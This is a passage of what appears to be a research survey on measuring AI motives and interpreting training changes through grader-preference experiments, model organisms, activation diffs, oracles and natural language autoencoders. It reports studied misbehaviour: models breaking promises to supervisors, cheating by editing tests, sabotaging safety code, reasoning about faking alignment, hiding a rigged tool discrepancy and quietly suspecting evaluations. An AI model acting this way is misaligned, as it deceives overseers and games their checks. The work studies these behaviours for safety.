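A single claim was not enough to tell which incentive a model had learned. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may be trying to please users and have inferred that they like double quotation marks too. In early experiments, models often made this kind of inference. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

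The researchers solved this by teaching the model about two parties who disagree. One copy learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. With R for the rate at which a copy's answers show f,

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A gap of zero could mean that the model follows neither party, or that the documents had no effect. Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so most of the results use log-odds:

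Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)).

### What happened to o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which should matter little and was included as a comparison. The three features were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. With six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies.

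Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or the EU. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The grader's gap grew clearly on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two, where it shrank slightly for some pairs.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested whether the model would break a promise. They taught the first and last checkpoints either that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it then needs to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with the gaps calculated from the formulas above.

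| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in percentage points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so reading that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Reading that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the promise-breaking. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it started, perhaps because all of them discuss honesty at length. Comparing the two sets is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone. A second test, in which the model comes under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

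A later checkpoint might also learn better from documents. The small gaps between the other parties don't fully rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and the EU would show no gap no matter how well it had learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately and found that none accounted for the change.

They also tested the method against known aims by training three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other tests, however, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. The training may have failed rather than the measurement, because the original model had also favoured the grader and this version had learned its new aim least well. An inspector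 who didn't know how the model was trained could not have told whether the training or the measurement had failed.

A null result from this method is hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before it worked, and models did not always recall the planted claims during a task. The evidence for growth comes from a single training run. The method also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being changed. Both would give the same results while a grader was present, but the second might stop cooperating once graders could no longer affect it.

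### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking may have grown in o3 because it is useful in almost every training environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, assigns a number to each training pressure on a trait, so that researchers can measure pressures they have mostly argued about in words. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

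The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competition between variants, shows the basic idea. If p_k is the share of attempts in which a model follows strategy k, R_k the average reward for that strategy, and R̄ the average over all strategies, then

dp_k/dt = p_k (R_k − R̄).

A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. For two strategies j and k, the equation also implies

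d/dt ln(p_j / p_k) = R_j − R_k,

so two strategies that earn the same reward keep the ratio they started with. This is the ambiguity of the coin again, now from the side of training.

Suppose a model usually follows a mediocre default, and two better strategies are available. One is a local habit that works only in a particular environment. The other, reward-seeking, is to work out what the grader rewards, which works in every environment. The local habit starts out a tenth as common as the default, and reward-seeking a thousandth as common. Both earn the same reward, and a strategy's ratio to the default doubles with every 100 tasks on which it is useful.

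After 1,000 tasks in one environment, both ratios have grown about a thousandfold. The local habit is now 100 times as common as the default, while reward-seeking is only as common as the default. If the same 1,000 tasks are split evenly across ten environments, each local habit is trained on only 100 tasks, and its ratio to the default doubles to one fifth. Reward-seeking is still trained on all 1,000 tasks, so it again becomes as common as the default, which makes it five times as common as the local habit in every environment.

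This calculation assumes that practice in one environment carries over completely to the others, which may not happen in real training. *Physics of RL* studies the same question with a toy model and finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

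The argument gives a reason why reward-seeking might beat narrow habits, but not why it should beat an honest attempt to do what the developer intended, which is also useful in every environment. By the replicator equation, reward-seeking gains on honest attempts only where it earns more reward, which happens when the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. Otherwise, which strategy is more common depends on their starting ratio. A toy model by Geodesic, an alignment research group, focuses on that ratio, which depends on pretraining and early fine-tuning. In the toy model, strategies that are already common tend to become more common. This is one reason to care about how a model behaves before reinforcement learning begins, even if its later scores are the same.

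### The same cheating under different instructions

A coding model can earn reward by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests. Earning reward in a way the developers did not intend is called reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when training rewards such cheating. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. One method was to end the program with a signal of success before the tests could fail.

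The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about how to appear aligned while pursuing something else. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks.

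The researchers then added a statement to the training prompts that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, a technique called inoculation prompting. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost all the time. The tricks and the reward were the same as before, but the model was now following instructions when it cheated, rather than acting against its developers' apparent wishes.

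Describing only the learned behaviour in the coding tasks would give "it cheats on tests" for both models. The likely explanation, which Puria (2026) gives in general terms in *Puria's Shortform*, is that rewarding a behaviour makes the model better at it and also strengthens whatever motivation produced it, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on. Changing the instructions can therefore change which motivation training strengthens. The persona selection model predicts much the same, since a character who cheats with permission need not be malicious.

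Inoculation doesn't always remove emergent misalignment. In *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers, so ordinary tests would miss it.

Højmark and colleagues found that training a model to cheat also makes it respond more strongly to its grader. Redwood Research had independently trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files that tested their work. In the coding-style measurement, the average gap in the grader's favour rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of editing them would not explain the increases. Two models can therefore learn to cheat in the same way but differ greatly in how strongly they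 respond to the grader. The difference between these two matched Redwood's own impression of them.

### Finding an aim that researchers had hidden

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model organism to test whether auditors could uncover a model's aim from its odd behaviour. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained a Claude model on synthetic documents describing them. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases in its answers and to avoid admitting it.

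The researchers left a few of the biases out of this second stage, so the model had read about them but had not been trained to act on them. It exploited them anyway. The description "it does whatever it believes reward models prefer" would have predicted this, even though it is shorter than a list of the trained habits, which would not have.

Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three of them had its weights and its training data, and all three found the aim, one in about 90 minutes. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the training documents and tried prompts that might bring out unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only send messages to the model and read its replies, and it failed. The replies did contain extra chocolate, but an unexpected ingredient doesn't point to reward models unless the auditor already has that idea. (Later work tested whether the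 model could be brought to describe its own aim.)

The audit was easier than most in one respect, because Marks and colleagues had taught the model its aim through documents that openly discussed reward models. A team with the training data could therefore find the aim written in English. When a model picks up an aim from rewards alone, there may be no such documents to find. The team without the data was in a position closer to that of an outsider examining a commercial model.

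### Whether models have motives that words can describe

Cases like this are the main argument for describing a model by its motives. Developers can test a model only in situations that are safe to create, but if they have identified the right motive, they can use it to predict what the model will do in the situations they can't test.

Researchers have tested this idea on small agents in mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red diamond, and then a different one, out of 24 combinations of shape and colour. The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent went for. An agent trained on red diamonds would often pursue other red objects as well. There are 276 possible pairs, but 24 numbers were enough to predict the choices well. Each object i has a value v_i, and

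P(agent chooses i over j) = exp(v_i) / (exp(v_i) + exp(v_j)).

If red diamonds have a value of 2 and red circles a value of 1, the agent should choose the diamond 73% of the time. The researchers could also predict the values from the order of training, even for orders they had not used to fit their method. The values therefore worked as a description of what the agents pursued, although "likes red" only roughly summarizes the 24 numbers. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for language models, whose possible situations can't all be listed.

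For language models, "motive" needs a definition that doesn't depend on feelings. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) defines motivations in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. A pattern is a motivation if it favours actions it believes will lead to some result. For example, a reward-seeking pattern favours actions it believes will lead to reward. A pattern that grabs rubbish whenever it is in view is not a motivation, because it needs no belief about results. A model can contain many patterns of both kinds, and it can have motivations without having one consistent long-term goal.

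This definition makes claims about motives testable, because changing the relevant belief should change the behaviour, as in the experiments on o3. But it also allows many motives that are hard to tell apart. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that all lead a model to do as well as possible in training, and the boundaries between them are blurred. For example, a model might seek high reward, or it might seek whatever makes training preserve its present behaviour. These two motives would lead to different behaviour only in unusual situations, and a real model might have something between them. Højmark and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by treating reward-seeking as a matter of degree and specific to a kind of task. A model may reason about graders when it writes code but respond mainly to the user's satisfaction in ordinary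 chat.

A model also might not have a single set of motives. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues from experience with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that the part of a model that talks to the user does not seem to control the part that writes code. Yudkowsky compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who worked for good relations and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. The claim rests on personal observation rather than measurement. If it is right, "the model wants to help" could accurately describe how a model talks but not how it writes code.

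The vocabulary may also be at fault. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, thinks that the words researchers now use for language models are probably poor ones, and that words more useful for understanding, predicting and aligning models would correspond more closely to what training strengthens or weakens. Those words might not be familiar. A model's tendency to flatter might depend on how approval, instructions and uncertainty interact, and a short English summary would lose most of that.

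A sentence about a model's motives has to specify a lot before anyone can check it. In the ticket adviser example, "It wants to please the grader" predicts that the chatbot will quote the old fare only if the chatbot knows about the old price list, believes that a grader will read its answer, and gives more weight to the grader than to the passenger buying the ticket.

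## Translating internal changes into text

An inspector who compares replies sees only the differences that the questions bring out. Training also changes what a model computes internally, and some of that change appears even on texts unrelated to the training. The inspector might therefore run the railway's chatbot on a soup recipe and learn from its internal computations that it had been trained on complaints about late trains.

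The basic evidence is the activation difference, which at layer ℓ and token j is

δ_{ℓ,j} = h^ft_{ℓ,j} − h^base_{ℓ,j},

where h^ft and h^base are the activations of the fine-tuned model and the base model. Both models process the recipe in much the same way, so the subtraction removes most of what the recipe contributed. The remainder comes from the training, but somebody still has to put it into words.

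### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that averaging activation differences can be enough to make traces of finetuning readable. They ran the original and finetuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and computed the differences between their middle-layer activations at the first five tokens of each sample. Averaging over the samples gave one vector, δ̄, for each of the five positions. They call their set of methods for reading these vectors the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

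One of the methods, Patchscope, turns a vector into words. It gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, so the model learns to repeat whatever comes next. It then puts the vector into the last slot and records which tokens the model predicts. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning.

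The researchers also used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. They added αδ̄ at every token and set α as high as they could without making the text incoherent. One small Gemma model had learned false facts about cake baking from invented documents. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cake-baking method.

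The lens was tested on 33 model organisms. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and a sample of steered and unsteered answers, and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. In some versions it could also prompt both models. A comparison agent could only prompt the models. Another language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

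| Agent | Prompts it could send | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A score of 2 required little more than naming the subject, such as cake baking. Higher scores required details, such as the false advice to bake at 450 degrees. The agent with the lens found enough details to score a 4 in less than a third of cases.

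For the railway's chatbot, the lens would probably produce words such as "delay" and "refund". These words describe the training data, but an inspector who saw them would still not know that the chatbot offers refunds for bad coffee. Averaging over thousands of texts preserves the changes that training made across all of them, but blurs changes that depend on the text, such as how the chatbot responds to an angry passenger.

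### Why the traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues present their success mainly as a warning about model organisms. Researchers usually build these by training on a single narrow subject, which seems to leave far clearer traces than ordinary training does. When Minder's team compared a fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model it came from, the agent identified the narrow fine-tuning about equally well, even though the difference also included all of the chat training. Chat training by itself left little or nothing that the lens could detect.

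They suspected overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples slightly better by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the fine-tuned model's shift along δ̄ and left everything else in place:

h̃ = P h^base + (I − P) h^ft, with P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ̄, so h̃ takes that part from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model. With this replacement, all three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift helped only with the narrow fine-tuning data. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at predicting web text, but replacing other directions harmed it about as much.

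Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, and even one ordinary document for every ten documents of false facts weakened them a lot. With equal amounts, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2. Mixing also made some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well. A company's training data is far more varied than any of these mixtures, so a method that works on 91% of narrowly trained models may find very little in a commercial model.

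### A diff tool for unrelated models

Subtraction makes sense only when one model descends from the other. The thousandth number in Llama's activations has nothing to do with the thousandth number in Qwen's. For models with different architectures, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two models at once. Each feature i has one vector, d_i^A, for rebuilding model A's activations and another, d_i^B, for rebuilding model B's. The ratio

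R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

is near 1 if the feature matters only to model A, and near 0.5 if both models share it.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features that belong to one model, because a feature that helps to rebuild both reduces the total error more. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares them to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so that nobody notices the word has no English equivalent. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the features into three groups: F_A for model A, F_B for model B and F_S for both. Apart from an auxiliary term, training minimises

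‖x_A − x̂_A(F_A, F_S)‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B(F_B, F_S)‖²,

so the features in F_A can help only with model A's activations x_A, and nothing pushes them to become shared.

The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. A language model labelled each feature based on texts that activated it, and the researchers checked promising ones by steering. One Qwen feature was associated with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused, and amplifying it produced propaganda. A feature in GPT-OSS controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but not the copyright feature.

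The tool found the Communist Party feature in all five training runs and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism in four. But most of the features it assigned to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Anthropic recommends using it to decide what to examine more closely. The tool also cannot determine where a feature came from. Llama and Qwen differ in their entire training, so a difference between them is not evidence about any particular round of it. The cause would be clearer when comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, but Jiralerspong and Bricken found in preliminary tests that the method could perform poorly there.

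### Asking a language model about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question in English. In an early layer, the program adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

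h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Rescaling every injected vector to the length of h lets the oracle read vectors from different sources, including activation differences. It also discards the size of v, so the oracle might describe what a difference is about but can't distinguish a trivial change from a large one.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle learned to answer questions about instructions the model had received (such as "talk like a pirate"), to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and to predict the words just before or after the point an activation came from. None of these examples used activations from a fine-tuned model.

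The researchers then applied it to models that another group had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, they fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and gave the models only a person's name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%. The name alone did not contain the answers, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations.

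An auditing agent that used the oracle on activation differences from models trained on bad advice scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as with ADL. Most of these models behaved well on subjects other than the narrow one they were trained on, so there may have been little more to find.

Oracles often guess wrong and seldom express doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that many answers were too vague to be wrong. It also describes a problem it calls text inversion. Because most of an oracle's training consisted of predicting nearby words, it can recover those words from the activation and paraphrase them. The paraphrase sounds like a report of the model's thoughts but contains only what a reader could get from the text.

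Their fuller account, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tests this. Qwen3 32B worked on mathematics problems, some of which lacked a necessary measurement. The researchers picked out 54 fragments of its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur whether or not the measurement was missing. The model's internal state differed between the two situations, but the oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of the 54 comparisons. It did better at detecting steering. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" vector, the oracle detected it before the model's text changed visibly. *Building better activation oracles* describes changes to the training and injection formula that made oracles more convenient to use, but calls the gains in capability marginal.

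Text inversion should matter less for activation differences, because both models were given the same text. But the oracle is also a capable language model that will answer a leading question. If an inspector asks whether the railway's chatbot has learned to respond to anger, the oracle might answer yes because of the activation or because of how the question was worded.

### Natural language autoencoders

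An oracle answers only the questions someone asks, and its training requires examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) described a method that needs neither questions nor known answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor (AR) then tries to reproduce the activation from the description only. The NLA is scored on how similar the reproduced activation is to the original, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Natural language autoencoders*.

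Training minimises the average squared error

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a sample from AV(h).

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖².

For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, the method used to train the Diplomacy agent. They compared several descriptions of the same activation instead of several games.

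To compare NLAs, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is what a reconstructor would get by ignoring the description and always answering h̄, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

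Without preparation, a verbalizer would write nonsense, because it has never had to read an activation in this form. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both halves of the NLA on these guesses usually raised the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

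### What the reward leaves out

Nothing in L directly rewards a true or readable description. A verbalizer could write "Tuesday" whenever a passenger is angry and still score well, as long as the reconstructor learned what "Tuesday" stood for. In early runs without Claude's guesses, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers use the guesses as a starting point and penalize moving too far from it.

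They also tested for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. That meaning could still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, and that a wrong description can be sufficient. Similarly, a library's shelf mark can lead a reader to the right book without describing its contents.

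*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the normal way and one whose training started from deliberately false guesses by Claude. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68. Yet when another Claude model checked the descriptions against the original text, it judged 99.3% of the second NLA's claims to be wrong.

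This was possible partly because the false guesses nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word seems to provide much of the information needed for reconstruction. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. Reinforcement learning did remove claims that were useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added to each of Claude's guesses a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within the first 12% of this training.

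Even the normal NLA was mostly wrong about the text, and the share of its claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The NLA that Anthropic trained for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. Its claims were correct 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. Its FVE, 0.61, was still lower than that of the less accurate Qwen NLA, so FVE is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing NLAs for different models.

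### Evaluations and errors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that training nevertheless makes descriptions more informative. They ran five tests where they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86%. These scores are useful for comparing NLAs, but a language model that read the original text instead of the activation would probably do well on all five tests.

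They also studied the false claims, which they call confabulations. Most were related to the subject but wrong in the details. For a passage about Korean history, for example, the NLA named a historical source that the passage did not mention. A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect varied too much to show whether any single claim was true. A description can mix true and false claims, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges the faithfulness of each claim separately.

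Researchers can check a description's claims about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check for the more interesting claims about what the model believes or intends, and the error rate for those could be higher or lower. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to test them. The researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. They then searched the NLA's descriptions for signs that the model knew the result was made up, such as the phrase "mock license records". The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use the test to compare NLAs.

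The evidence conflicts on whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level while the writing deteriorated. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied NLAs for smaller open models and found that false claims increased as the writing deteriorated. They suggest training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, and report that this slowed both changes without making the descriptions less useful.

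### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. Some early versions of the model answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the first possible hint of Russian in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions often mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned others.

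The researchers guessed that the training data contained messages translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and they confirmed this by finding such examples. The NLA had described only what the model represented while reading a message, not how training had caused it.

In another case, the model used a tool to calculate a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this account.

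The researchers also gave Opus 4.6 the test on which o3 had followed its grader, asking for a random odd number while the prompt described a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

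Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original), then h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The model now gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when the researchers steered it with a random vector. This is evidence that the description included part of the cause. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

The railway could do the same by changing "angry" to "calm" in a description of the coffee complaint. If the chatbot then stopped offering a refund, that would support the claim that it responds to anger. A failure would be harder to interpret. In a similar test, the researchers tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded only about half the time, perhaps because the model also stored its plan in other layers or at other tokens.

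NLAs also detected signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it had not said so. Noqta, a website that summarised Anthropic's announcement, reports such signs in 16% of tests involving destructive code, 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and more common when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested. The researchers warn that the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested, because they counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled tokens produced a description suggesting this suspicion.

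### Finding a hidden aim

The audit cases had no answer key, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the model organism that does whatever it believes reward models prefer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor. To succeed, it had to establish that the organism knew about the supposed biases of reward models. Listing odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough.

Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, according to Noqta's summary. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found a description that connected it to known biases of reward models. The human team without training data had failed to make this connection. SAEs did not reliably help, because they had features for individual biases but none for the general idea.

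NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditors found. Access to NLAs raised the success rate of auditors who could search all of the training data, but did not help those who could search only the pretraining data, where the documents about reward models were easy to find. The result also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who had chosen that layer would have missed the aim.

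The NLA's own training data did not include the documents about reward models, but both of its halves started as copies of the organism, which had been trained on those documents. Some of what the verbalizer wrote may therefore have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. If so, the method would partly resemble the adapters of Goel and colleagues, which make a fine-tuned model describe itself.

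### Using NLAs on activation differences

An NLA normally describes one model's activations, and its description may include much that was there before the training being studied. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) tests whether a verbalizer can instead describe the difference between two models' activations. These differences are unlike anything the verbalizer was trained on, because they lack the large component that all of a model's activations share.

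The researchers first tried arithmetic on words within one model. If a verbalizer reads sums and differences sensibly, the vector

h(woman) + h(king) − h(man)

should produce a description containing "queen". They tested about 30,000 such combinations, including capitals and past tenses, on NLAs for four open models. With activations taken at the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the right word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. Some of these answers might have come from one of the other words alone, as "Baghdad" might suggest "Iraq". In cases where the third word alone never produced the answer, the success rate was still 77–82%. Verbalizers can therefore read subtractions, at least when the subject is a single word.

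The researchers also checked whether an NLA trained for one model works on its fine-tuned versions. Light fine-tuning hardly reduced the FVE for Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, and sometimes raised it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the fine-tuning. A version of Qwen trained further on more than five trillion tokens, mostly code, had changed so much that the original NLA was useless. A company that wanted to describe months of training might therefore have to train a new NLA, which takes a lot of computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the reinforcement learning of one 27-billion-parameter model.

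The researchers also tested models fine-tuned to keep a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of these models, at least one description contained the secret word. The best places to look were before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers that structure a chat. A model's activations depend only on the text so far, so the activations there are the same whatever the user asks. An inspector could therefore find the word without thinking of a good question or having the model write anything.

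Two secret words, "book" and "song", appeared in the descriptions of many organisms, including those with other secrets. Without comparing descriptions across organisms, an inspector might have credited the NLA with finding words that it tends to produce anyway. These organisms were also trained narrowly, so the warning about unusually clear traces applies to them too.

NLAs did less well on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad advice. An agent described the fine-tuning from one method's output, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5. The agent in the last column had no such output but could send up to five prompts to both models.

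| Subject of the bad advice | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Conversation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Three organisms are too few to rank the methods firmly, and the oracle came first on finance but well behind the other two methods on medicine. The NLA's weakness probably comes from its training. Its descriptions usually open with the type of text, such as "Blog-style article tone", because that helps with reconstruction. These labels appeared in nearly every description, while the subject of the fine-tuning appeared in only some, so the agent mistook the labels for the main finding.

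Finally, the researchers trained two NLAs further on word analogies and activation differences, adding a bonus α whenever a description contained the right word t:

r = −MSE(h, AR(z)) + α · 1[z contains t]

Here MSE is the mean squared error of the reconstruction, and h is the vector to describe. On organisms held out of this training, the Qwen NLA's rate of naming the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, and it seldom named another organism's word. The Gemma NLA's rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Gemma NLA's descriptions mentioned hints and concealment more often than before, while the Qwen NLA's mentioned them less often, perhaps because the bonus rewarded naming the secret word and not describing what the model did with it.

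## Training a model to report what it has learned

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders use a second network to put a model's internal state into words. But a language model can already write English, so it might be able to describe its own training. The railway's staff could ask their chatbot whether it treats angry passengers differently, but it will answer whether or not it has any information about itself.

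### Describing behaviour that the training data never names

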